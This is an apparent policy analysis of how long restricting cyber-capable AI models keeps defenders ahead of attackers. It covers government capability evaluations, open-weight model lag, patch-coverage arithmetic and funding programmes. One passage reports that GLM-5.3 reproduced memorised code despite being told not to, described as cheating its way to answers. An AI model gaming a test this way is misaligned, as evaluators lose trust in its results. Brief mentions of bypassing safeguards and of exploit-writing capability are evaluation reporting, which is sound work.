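AISI's main test of a complete attack is a 32-step simulation called "The Last Ones". The model starts with access to a corporate network of about 20 machines and must move through four sections of it. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. The network has no active defenders, and setting off alerts carries no penalty.

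AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* found that the model improved significantly on earlier ones in cyber simulations. GPT-5.5 did about as well, completing two of its ten runs, while Mythos Preview completed three. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 also passed 71.4% of AISI's expert-level tasks in single skills, compared with 68.6% for Mythos Preview and 52.4% for GPT-5.4. By these measures, Anthropic's lead over OpenAI lasted 16 days.

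However, public users did not get all the capability those scores measure. When AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, compared models in July, they tested the closed American models without the safeguards used in the public versions, to find the upper limit of the models' ability. If AISI tested GPT-5.5 the same way in the spring, the scores came from a model that refuses less than the public one. In OpenAI's May demonstration, for example, only verified users got a working exploit.

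GPT-5.5 gave many more defenders a model comparable to Mythos Preview, but attackers still had to defeat its safeguards or pass OpenAI's checks. The Glasswing partners lost their advantage over other defenders much sooner than their advantage over attackers.

### How far open-weight models lag

For the July comparison, AISI tested two Chinese open-weight models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and looked for closed models that had performed about as well. It used 70 of its 96 single-skill tasks so that it could include older results. A technically trained person with little security experience could solve the 18 easiest tasks, while the 8 hardest usually take more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

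At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, a lag of five months. AISI found the same matches when it used all 96 tasks and allowed 50 million tokens for each, to check whether a small token budget had hidden an advantage of stronger models. CAISI (2026) also judged GLM-5.2 similar to Opus 4.6 in cyber ability.

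The open models did worse on long attacks. In the simulation "The Last Ones", GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest models even when it was released. AISI gives these results less weight because it has only a few simulations. It also could not tell whether a model stalled because it lacked the skill for the next step or lost track of a long plan. The difference affects the risk, since a human attacker could take over the planning.

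AISI concluded that open models lagged by four to seven months. In its internal tests of open models released between January and September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months. AISI thinks its setup slightly underestimated the open models because it did not adapt the tests to get the best out of them. The open models were also much cheaper. DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 on tasks that both solved every time, so an attacker could make about 45 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

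AISI warned against extrapolating from these results. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro had caught up with closed models released before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which brought some of the largest jumps in cyber ability AISI had seen. The July results did not show whether open models would match those jumps as quickly.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, released Kimi K3 on 16 July, 100 days after Glasswing began, and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. According to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the most capable American models.

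Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview had completed three, but a model with a 30% success rate would complete at most one of ten runs about 15% of the time, so the difference in completed runs is not enough to conclude that Kimi K3 was worse. By August, the best closed models were completing six or seven runs out of ten.

The gap was much clearer in ExploitBench, which has 41 tasks based on flaws in Chrome's V8 engine. Kimi K3 never ran its own code on the target, the most serious outcome, while the most capable models did so in 20 of the 41 tasks on average. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of the tasks. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern. Kimi K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks, but it had no confirmed successes in FrontierCyber, the company's test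 on real devices and software.

GLM-5.3 followed in August, two months after Z.ai released GLM-5.2. Axios reported in *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) that Z.ai had trained the model to find flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments. According to Z.ai's model card, *GLM-5.3*, the model has the same base as GLM-5.2, and additional training more than doubled its scores on exploitation tests. A developer can therefore catch up a long way without paying to train a new base model.

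Z.ai gave selected security partners access to the model before it published the weights. It had planned to wait two weeks but published them three days early, on 25 August, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*.

Kumari reports that in Anthropic's tests on ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 wrote complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56. Chance could easily produce that difference of 1.5 percentage points. On this test, an open-weight model matched the April jump in about four and a half months, near the short end of AISI's range. Fasano and colleagues wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived", and that GLM-5.3's weak safeguards significantly increase the cyber abilities available to malicious actors. In early June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have such models in 6 to 12 months, but the first set of open weights came 12 weeks later.

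Other tests put GLM-5.3 further behind:

- CAISI estimated that it lagged the leading American systems by around four months, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used an Epoch AI index that combines several cyber tests, and put the lag at six to seven months.
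- Irregular found that GLM-5.3 could complete 3 of 13 long attack scenarios at least once. The company had first seen this kind of progress in a closed model with GPT-5.2 in December 2025, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*. That would make the lag about eight months. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 10 scenarios in a similar but not identical test.

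The lag seems to be shorter for single exploits than for whole attacks. The estimates also use different baselines, since CAISI's four-month figure compares GLM-5.3 with the leading American models, while Anthropic's test compares it with one specific model.

Memorisation may have inflated some of GLM-5.3's results. In a separate test, it reproduced code from memory after Irregular had told it not to, and Pogorelec reports that this happened in about 80% of the successful flaw-finding runs that Irregular examined. A model that has memorised old flaws may be much worse at finding new ones. But Anthropic's researchers also used GLM-5.3 to find several unknown flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. The model combined them into an attack that could read files on the computer of anyone who visited a malicious page. Experts took part in that work, so it shows how much the model can help a skilled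 attacker but is weak evidence of how much it would help a beginner.

### What four to seven months protects

A lag of four to seven months from 7 April ends between 7 August and 7 November 2026. GLM-5.3's weights came out within that period. The head start protects users from a flaw only if maintainers have patched it and the users have installed the patch by then, so:

protected share = share of flaws patched × share of users who have installed the patches

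If maintainers have patched half the flaws and 80% of users have installed the patches, the protected share is 40%.

Installation takes time too. The median time to fully resolve a flaw on the US government's list of known exploited vulnerabilities has risen from 32 to 43 days, according to Aspen Digital (2026). Suppose that half of the remaining users install any patch every 43 days, and that maintainers release patches at a steady pace throughout the head start. In a head start of 122 days, a patch released on day 36 reaches 75% of users before the end, one released on day 79 reaches 50%, and one released on the last day reaches nobody. For a head start of T days, the average is:

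installed share = 1 − (1 − 2^(−T/43)) / (0.693 × T/43)

The table combines this with three values for the share of flaws patched by the end. One is 12%, Anthropic's November figure for open-source software. The other two, 50% and 90%, are assumptions.

| End of the head start | Days | Users who have installed the patches | Protected, if 12% of flaws are patched | Protected, if 50% are patched | Protected, if 90% are patched |
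|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 August (four months) | 122 | 56% | 7% | 28% | 51% |
| 25 August (GLM-5.3) | 140 | 60% | 7% | 30% | 54% |
| 7 November (seven months) | 214 | 72% | 9% | 36% | 65% |

Three more months add about two percentage points if maintainers have patched 12% of the flaws, but 14 points if they have patched 90%. Raising the patched share from 12% to 50% adds 21 points even with the shortest head start. For open-source software, faster repair would help far more than a longer restriction. A company that repairs its own code quickly is closer to the last column, where extra time helps more.

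The table understates the value of time in one respect, because maintainers also write more patches when they have a longer head start. If the patched share grew steadily to 12% by November, it would have been about 7% in early August, and the protected share would have risen from 4% to only 9%. The 12% would be lower if it counted the many flaws that Anthropic's models had found but nobody had yet reported. It also excludes what Glasswing partners fixed in their own products, which may be most of the repairs and would raise the figure.

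These figures include flaws that defenders would have repaired even if everyone had received Mythos Preview in April, and those would have to be subtracted to find the benefit of restriction. Patches can also create danger before the head start ends, because attackers can work out a flaw from its patch. Aspen Digital cites data that put the average time from public disclosure to exploitation at less than a day. At that speed, a user who waits 43 days to install a patch is exposed for about six weeks, even if attackers have no model like Mythos Preview.

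Under the same assumptions, a very short restriction can do little. Even if Z.ai's partners had found and patched every flaw on the first day of a two-week delay, only 20% of users would have installed the patches by the time the weights came out.

A developer can give defenders a new head start by restricting each stronger model. OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers on 5 November 2026. If open models take the same four to seven months to catch up, that head start would end between March and June 2027. Restrictions no longer keep attackers from abilities that open models have matched, but they can still delay access to newer ones. This qualifies Aspen Digital's argument that restrictions may become less and less effective as open models catch up. The new head start covers only flaws that older models could not find, since attackers can already use GLM-5.3 to look for the others.

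### After the weights came out

If the head start mattered, attacks should have increased after it ended. More than a month after Z.ai published GLM-5.3, Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects AI, saw little evidence that much had changed. He argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" even if Mythos had become an open-weight model in April. He expected more security incidents as existing trends sped up, but no sudden change in the level of risk.

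Lambert was less confident by 30 October. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes a wave of critical flaw disclosures that people had begun to call "Black October". He still largely defended his view, but he was nervous about it and thought "fine" might be the wrong word for an expensive and difficult period of repair.

Neither the quiet September nor the busy October shows how long a restriction keeps defenders ahead. Defenders had used Mythos Preview for 140 days before GLM-5.3 arrived, so the calm that followed does not show what would have happened in April without that head start. Criminals may also need months to build a new model into their operations. The October disclosures show that people were finding more flaws, but defenders with restricted models also find flaws. To attribute the wave to open weights, investigators would need evidence from actual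 attacks that the attackers had used an open-weight model.

Lambert also points out that an exploit is only one part of an attack. Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could take files from the computer of any Firefox user who visited it, but a criminal would still have to get people to visit. The example also shows that a head start has limits, because attackers with an open model could still find a way in even after Mozilla had fixed 271 flaws in a single version of Firefox with the help of Mythos Preview.

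### Biology, where nobody can send out a patch

Defences against a pathogen take longer to deploy than a software fix, which one engineer can write and millions of machines can download. Scientists have to develop a vaccine and test it on people, manufacturers have to produce the doses, and health workers have to give them to one person at a time. A head start of a few months might not cover even the first of these steps.

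DNA synthesis screening works at an earlier stage, when companies that make DNA to order check whether a customer has asked for a dangerous sequence. The calculation for software patches doesn't apply here. Each installed patch protects one more machine, so 90% coverage protects 90% of machines. But if nine of ten DNA suppliers screen their orders, an attacker can go to the tenth, and the protection may be close to zero until that supplier screens too.

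AISI warns that its results for cyber ability do not carry over to other capabilities, so the lag in biology could be longer or shorter. If an open-weight model matches a restricted one after seven months, but governments start when the restricted model appears and need 24 months to get every DNA supplier to screen orders, anyone could download the capability and buy unscreened DNA for 17 months. The first developer could not close this gap by restricting its own model for the full 24 months, because the open model would already be available. Governments could close it by starting 17 months earlier.

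When defences take a long time to build, starting earlier therefore helps more than having a single developer restrict its model for longer. Starting early is also easier in biology than in software in one way, because governments can require screening, stockpile protective equipment and fund vaccines against known pathogens before a new model exists, while software defenders need the model itself to find the flaws it can find.

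Longer restriction is still useful while no open model has the same ability. It may also hinder defenders less than in cybersecurity, because screening orders or making vaccines does not require everyone involved to have a model that explains how to grow a dangerous virus. But a head start is supposed to end in a release, and in biology, waiting a fixed number of months does not make the release safe. It would make more sense to wait until particular defences work, such as all suppliers screening their orders. That would help only if developers of open-weight models waited as well.

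CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocks fewer sensitive biology questions than American models do, and that users who run it on their own machines can get around its safeguards. These findings don't show whether the model's answers would help anyone make a weapon. An attacker would also need materials, equipment and laboratory skill, which a downloaded model cannot supply. These obstacles may give defenders against biological attacks more time than model release dates suggest, though cyber benchmarks can't show how much.

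## Which actors benefit from each approach

A head start helps only defenders who can act on what they learn. They need a capable model, money to run it, staff who understand the results and authority to change the affected system. A browser maker already has everything except the model, while a rural water company may have none of the four.

The table rates how much each form of access or openness helps different groups. For attackers, it rates how much they gain.

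| Actor | Main shortage | Partner access | Verified access | Public tools | Public evaluations | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large software owners | Early access | Large | Some | Some | Little | Little |
| Security vendors | Models they can build into products | Large | Large | Some | Some | Some |
| Volunteer maintainers | Time | Some | Little | Some | Little | Some |
| Hospitals, utilities and local governments | Staff, and authority to install fixes | Some | Little | Little | Little | Little |
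| Governments outside the first partner countries | Access that nobody abroad can withdraw | Little | Some | Some | Large | Large |
| Regulators, buyers, insurers, independent researchers and small developers | Independent evidence | Little | Some | Some | Large | Some |
| Attackers | A capable model without safeguards | Little | Some | Some | Little | Large |

The ratings are judgements. The evidence is strongest for large software owners, because their repairs are partly documented, and for small utilities and maintainers, because others have described their staffing and available time. The ratings for insurers and foreign governments are mostly inferred.

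### Large software owners

Apple, Google and Microsoft already had engineers, money and control over their own updates, and lacked only access to the model until Anthropic gave them Mythos Preview. Mozilla's 271 fixes in a single version of Firefox show how quickly such a company can use that access. Infobae's *Eléctricas de Estados Unidos usan la IA Mythos de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. That figure comes from Anthropic via Centrii, a security firm with access to Mythos, and counts flaws whether or not they were fixed.

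With wider access, these companies lose their exclusivity but keep their protection. They also have less use for open weights because they can buy stronger models, except when they can't send code or records to an outside provider. Both points are inferences from what the companies already have.

Even large companies are slow to install other people's fixes. Business Standard cites a study that found a half-life of 358 days for flaws in third-party components, meaning half were still unfixed after that time. At that rate, companies would have fixed only about 24% of such flaws in the 140 days between the start of Glasswing and the release of GLM-5.3's weights.

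IBM and Red Hat modelled a hypothetical flaw in JAXB, a Java tool for exchanging data. They estimated that it could affect 285,000 applications and that repairing each one separately would take 20 engineering hours and cost $2,500, for a total of 5.7 million hours and $712.5 million. The two companies sell shared repairs, so they benefit from a high estimate. But the example helps explain how a bank can fix its own code in days and still run an old library a year later.

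### Security vendors

Security vendors can use a restricted model on their own code and sell products built on the model. OpenAI invites companies in its partner programme to embed its cyber models in their products, and by September they had announced more than 35 products and services. Dragos, which protects industrial networks, joined Glasswing and applied Mythos Preview to its own products.

Axios observed that competitive advantage in cybersecurity used to come mainly from talent, data and infrastructure, and now also comes from access to models. A vendor without access may lose customers to a less skilled rival that has it. Verified access reduces this problem if the developer applies the same rules to every vendor. Public tools also help because a small firm can combine them with a generally available model.

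Anthropic's critical infrastructure programme, launched in October, also works through vendors. *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure* (Sabin, 2026) reports that eleven security companies, consultancies and equipment makers will receive models, on-site engineers and threat research to find and fix flaws in their customers' systems. This is sensible, because a power company is more likely to let a contractor it knows work on its controls. But Anthropic did not say whether the partners get the models free or who pays for the computing, so a utility that cannot afford the contractor may get nothing.

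### Volunteer maintainers

Open-source maintainers mainly lack time. In a 2024 Linux Foundation survey cited by Business Standard, 63% of respondents named lack of time as an obstacle to contributing, and 34% named lack of funding. In a survey that year by the software company Tidelift, half of the maintainers said they were unpaid or inadequately paid, and 60% had quit or considered quitting. Paid maintainers were 55% more likely to carry out important security practices, but pay may not be the cause, since companies may choose to pay the maintainers of projects that are already well run.

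These surveys came before a flood of accurate AI-generated reports made the shortage worse in 2026. A maintainer who is behind on reports gains little from verified access to a model that produces more of them. Public tools and cheap open-weight models are more useful because maintainers can run them when they have time, for example before a new version comes out.

The Defender Advantage Fund only partly addresses the shortage. Anthropic intends its $35 million in Claude credits for three purposes: patching known flaws in widely used projects, automating scans and repairs in ways that other projects can copy, and making software resistant to whole classes of attack. The third could save the most time in the long run, because a project that rules out a type of flaw stops getting reports about it.

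Cash would be more flexible than credits. If a maintainer costs $150,000 a year, $35 million would employ 233 of them for a year. Through Glasswing, Anthropic donated $4 million directly to open-source security organisations, about a ninth of the value of the credits. It planned to start with a few large pilot grants and said in August that it would describe the first recipients within weeks. The number of flaws the fund will help to repair can't be inferred from its size, because it depends on whether the recipients have people to review the patches.

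Anthropic's free OSS Scanner is also a poor fit for the most overstretched projects, since it is meant for teams that already keep up with serious reports. Help Net Security adds that Anthropic prioritizes established projects important to infrastructure and users' security. *Anthropic Cyber Mission enlists CrowdStrike, Hitachi to defend grids* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic limits its liability for the service to $1,000. If a maintainer accepts a suggested patch that creates a new flaw, as one of the patches sent to curl would have done, most of the harm will fall on the project and its users.

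### Hospitals, utilities and local governments

Duke Energy and other large American power companies spent months asking Anthropic and the government for access to the most powerful models. They got it in late summer and were still testing the models and integrating them into their defences in November, according to Infobae. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights on 25 August, so these companies had almost no head start over attackers who could use an open model.

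Access is a minor problem for small utilities. The United States has about 100,000 water districts, and the small ones typically have one to three technical employees who cover several jobs, a former White House cyber official said in MeriTalk's *Compute Demand Raises Stakes for Water Utility Cybersecurity*. These employees need help deciding which of a hundred findings matter. Even when they know what to fix, operators often can't switch off their control systems to install the fix, so known flaws can stay open for years, as Constantin notes. Hospitals face a similar limit with medical devices because they usually have to wait for the manufacturer to supply an update.

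Developers have mainly offered these organisations cheaper use of their models. In June Anthropic set aside up to $15 million in credits for state, local, tribal and territorial governments, with smaller ones limited to $100,000 each. At that limit, the credits would cover 150 governments. StateScoop's *Anthropic launches $15M cyber defense program* reports that California and Texas joined at the start, and that the programme includes weekly training but not access to Mythos. It also reports Anthropic's claim that one state's security team found more than 40 flaws within hours, but not how many the team fixed.

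By October, Anthropic said it had reached more than half the states. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, writes that Anthropic offered these states models and technical support, whereas Constantin writes that Anthropic had given them both. If Johnson is right, the figure measures Anthropic's outreach, not the states' use of its models.

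OpenAI has promised far more in *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026), which commits $1 billion in subsidised access, training and technical support. OpenAI wants defenders to use it within about six months. Water and power companies, local governments, small banks, non-profits and open-source maintainers get priority. OpenAI said 2,000 organisations and workspaces already had approval for Daybreak, but its examples were cybersecurity companies, defence organisations and law enforcement.

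OpenAI's best evidence that flaws get fixed comes from an earlier, smaller effort. After attacks on American water systems, it offered the affected states and utilities up to $1 million in free credits, along with technical help. OpenAI says teams used this support to review code, develop patches and confirm the fixes without interrupting water service. It did not say how many utilities took part or how many flaws they fixed.

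The newer programme includes a pilot with MS-ISAC, a centre that provides threat information and security services to thousands of public bodies, including hospitals and schools. OpenAI has not disclosed the size of the pilot's first group, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. OpenAI also reported that utilities from 40 states had attended a meeting, which shows interest but not use. StateScoop lists MS-ISAC among the programmes that lost federal support, so part of the private money is replacing support the government withdrew.

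Under a separate OpenAI offer, governments in the United States pay no licence fee and half the usual price for usage from October 2026 to December 2028, according to the company's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* (2026). A town with 100 employees would save $40,500 in licence fees over the 27 months. Every verified government body can get Daybreak Blue at half price, but those that need Daybreak Red to test exploits must apply and pay full price. More than a million government employees already had ChatGPT under earlier agreements. OpenAI's detailed examples of the offer's benefits are about office work, such as digitising tax forms, so they are weak evidence that it will improve security.

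Programmes that send people to help fit small utilities better:

- Accenture, Dragos and the training organisation SANS Institute are putting $10 million into free tools, installation and training for up to 500 utilities. That is $20,000 each. Any American utility with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, which the founders say covers 97% of them, according to Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*.
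- Texas and the White House are running Project Watershed 250, which gives participating water companies free assessments, defensive tools and help with repairs.
- A new group is helping rural water companies find resources, and utilities in 26 states are receiving free help, as reported by Geller (2026), in *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help*.

These efforts are small and too new to have a record of repairs. Even if all 500 places went to water companies, they would reach about 0.5% of the country's water districts. But unlike a subsidised model, these efforts pay for the work that a small utility can't do itself.

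Anthropic recognises the limits of its own approach. It wrote in October that critical infrastructure is "hard to defend in many ways that AI cannot fix", and said in Anthropic (2026) that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough. Sabin points out that nobody has explained how the infrastructure programme's partners will test and install fixes without disrupting a utility.

### Cheap models for poor defenders and attackers

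AISI compared the cost of running open-weight and closed models on its cyber tests. The single-task figures include only tasks that both models solved every time. The long runs are attempts at a simulated network attack with a budget of 100 million tokens.

| Test | Open-weight model | Closed model | Price ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single task | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $0.28 | Claude Opus 4.5, $12.50 | 45 |
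| Single task | GLM-5.2, $6.12 | Claude Opus 4.6, $15.17 | 2.5 |
| Long run | DeepSeek V4-Pro, $1.19 | Claude Opus 4.5, about $85 | 71 |
| Long run | GLM-5.2, $46 | Claude Opus 4.6, about $85 | 1.8 |

The very low price is therefore particular to DeepSeek. GLM-5.2, the more capable of the two open models, saved much less. All of these figures use the developers' advertised prices. An organisation that runs a model on its own machines also has to pay for hardware and for someone to maintain it.

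A defender with little money can still do a lot with a cheap model. A $100,000 grant would pay for 8,000 of these AISI tasks with Opus 4.5, and the same tasks would cost $2,240 with DeepSeek. The tasks test attack skills, so scanning a town's software would cost a different amount. But the price of running a model is unlikely to be the town's biggest obstacle.

Staff time reduces the saving. If an engineer who costs $60 an hour takes 30 minutes to check each result, the total cost per result is $42.50 with Opus 4.5 and $30.28 with DeepSeek. Using DeepSeek therefore cuts the total cost by 29%, even though the model itself is 98% cheaper.

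Attackers can often skip human review because they can see whether an exploit worked. With $1,000, they could attempt 80 tasks at Opus 4.5's price or about 3,570 at DeepSeek's. Low prices therefore help attackers more than understaffed defenders when both use the same model. Low prices don't help with tasks the cheap model can never solve, and thousands of failed attempts on a real network may alert its owner.

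### Governments outside the first partner countries

A government outside the United States can lose access to an American model because of a decision in Washington, as the suspension of Mythos 5 in June showed. Anthropic restored access for selected organisations late that month, with the US government's permission (Moon, 2026, *Anthropic gets US government's permission to redeploy its Mythos cybersecurity AI model*). A foreign ministry with enough money and staff to use Mythos might still be unable to guarantee that its defences will work next week.

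Anthropic did not identify the countries it added to Glasswing in June, as ERP Today's *Anthropic Expands Project Glasswing into Critical Infrastructure* notes. OpenAI's $1 billion programme began in the United States, with partner countries to follow, and only American governments qualify for its government discount. Verified access is more open to foreign applicants, though the US government has a say in Anthropic's highest tier.

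These governments benefit when a partner repairs shared software, but nobody else will look for flaws in their tax or health systems. Open weights have a clear advantage for that work because no provider or foreign government can withdraw them.

The leading open-weight models in AISI's comparisons are Chinese. A government that adopts one avoids depending on the US government for the copy it has, but may depend on a Chinese company for the next version. It also needs its own experts to check how the model behaves. Weighing these two forms of dependence is a political judgement that governments cannot make from test results alone.

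### Who uses evaluation results

Published evaluations are most useful to people making decisions about models they did not build. A hospital buyer, an insurer or a small developer usually can't commission a private test from a company such as Irregular.

Governments already use shared tests. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the British and American institutes used Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench in their joint assessment of Kimi K3. Officials could therefore compare the model with its rivals without relying on Moonshot AI's own claims. AISI also cited its estimate of how far open models lag to support official British advice to strengthen basic defences.

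These institutes test models and advise governments, but they don't license models. The classified process under the US executive order links testing more closely to regulation, but a foreign regulator or a hospital can't use results it can't see. *Cyber risks sharpen as open-source AI closes gap with frontier models* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that financial regulators were also seeking more information about frontier AI in June. Published tests could give them some of that information without each regulator having to build a laboratory.

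CSIS recommends that the US government work with companies that know the most capable models to set a security baseline for the software it buys. For example, a department could refuse any product in which a named model finds a serious flaw that the supplier hasn't fixed.

Private buyers can already compare models by cost per successful repair, which is the cost per attempt on CWE-bench divided by the success rate. This is about $0.07 for DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and about $2.76 for Claude Opus 5.5. A company with a reliable way to check patches could try the cheaper model first and use the more expensive one only for the vulnerabilities the first fails to fix.

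A small developer can also use the benchmark. Four attempts at each of the 100 public tasks would cost $16 at DeepSeek's price of $0.04 per attempt, and the published grading code would show the developer where its model fails. Independent researchers can use the same tasks and code to check a company's claims.

An insurer could use the results to set its terms, though this is an inference. For example, the models' weak repair plans in SecRespond would be a good reason to require a human investigator after a break-in. But a score can't replace an inspection of the customer's own network, where unpatched machines may matter more than the choice of model.

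### What attackers gain

Attackers gain the most from open weights and the least from partner access, provided that outsiders can't get in. Verified access falls in between, because it creates more accounts to steal than partner access does, but the developer can close them. Public tools help attackers who already have a model, and published evaluations mainly help attackers choose one.

Attackers also have an organisational advantage because they don't need budget approval or a maintenance window to change a system. Infobae cites data from Palo Alto Networks showing that the fastest AI-assisted attacks go from first access to data theft in 25 minutes, while an average company takes days to detect an intrusion. Palo Alto Networks sells detection products, so it has a commercial interest in this contrast. But if the figures are roughly right, a utility with two technicians needs someone else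 to monitor its network overnight more than a better scanner.

### The developers' commercial interest

Restricted release can be profitable. Axios noted that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from dangerous abilities while keeping them away from attackers, as both companies considered going public. Scarcity also makes the models more attractive to security vendors whose competitors already have them. A high score on a public test advertises a restricted model as well as providing evidence of its abilities.

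Support programmes bring in future customers. Anthropic's credits work only for Claude, and OpenAI's discount runs for 27 months, long enough for a government office to build its routines around OpenAI's products. A credit also costs the developer less than its face value if it normally charges more than it spends to run the model. Engadget says that Anthropic and Google depend on open-source software themselves, so free scanning also protects their own businesses.

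Commercial motives don't make the safety argument for restricted release wrong. A developer that sells a model to only a few hundred organisations gives up revenue from everyone else, at least for a time. Developers of open-weight models have their own interests, as do companies such as NVIDIA that sell the chips to run them. Restricted release alone is weak evidence of a developer's motive, because a purely commercial developer and a purely cautious one could both choose it.

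Decisions that cost the developer money are more informative. Cash grants would let maintainers pay themselves or use a competitor's model, and equal terms for all qualified security vendors would make access less of a sales advantage. A developer could also fund outside engineers to install fixes at utilities that will never become large customers. Anthropic's $4 million in donations and OpenAI's technical help for water companies are steps in this direction. However, most of Anthropic's announced funding is credits for its own models, and OpenAI has not said how much of its $1 billion will pay for people.
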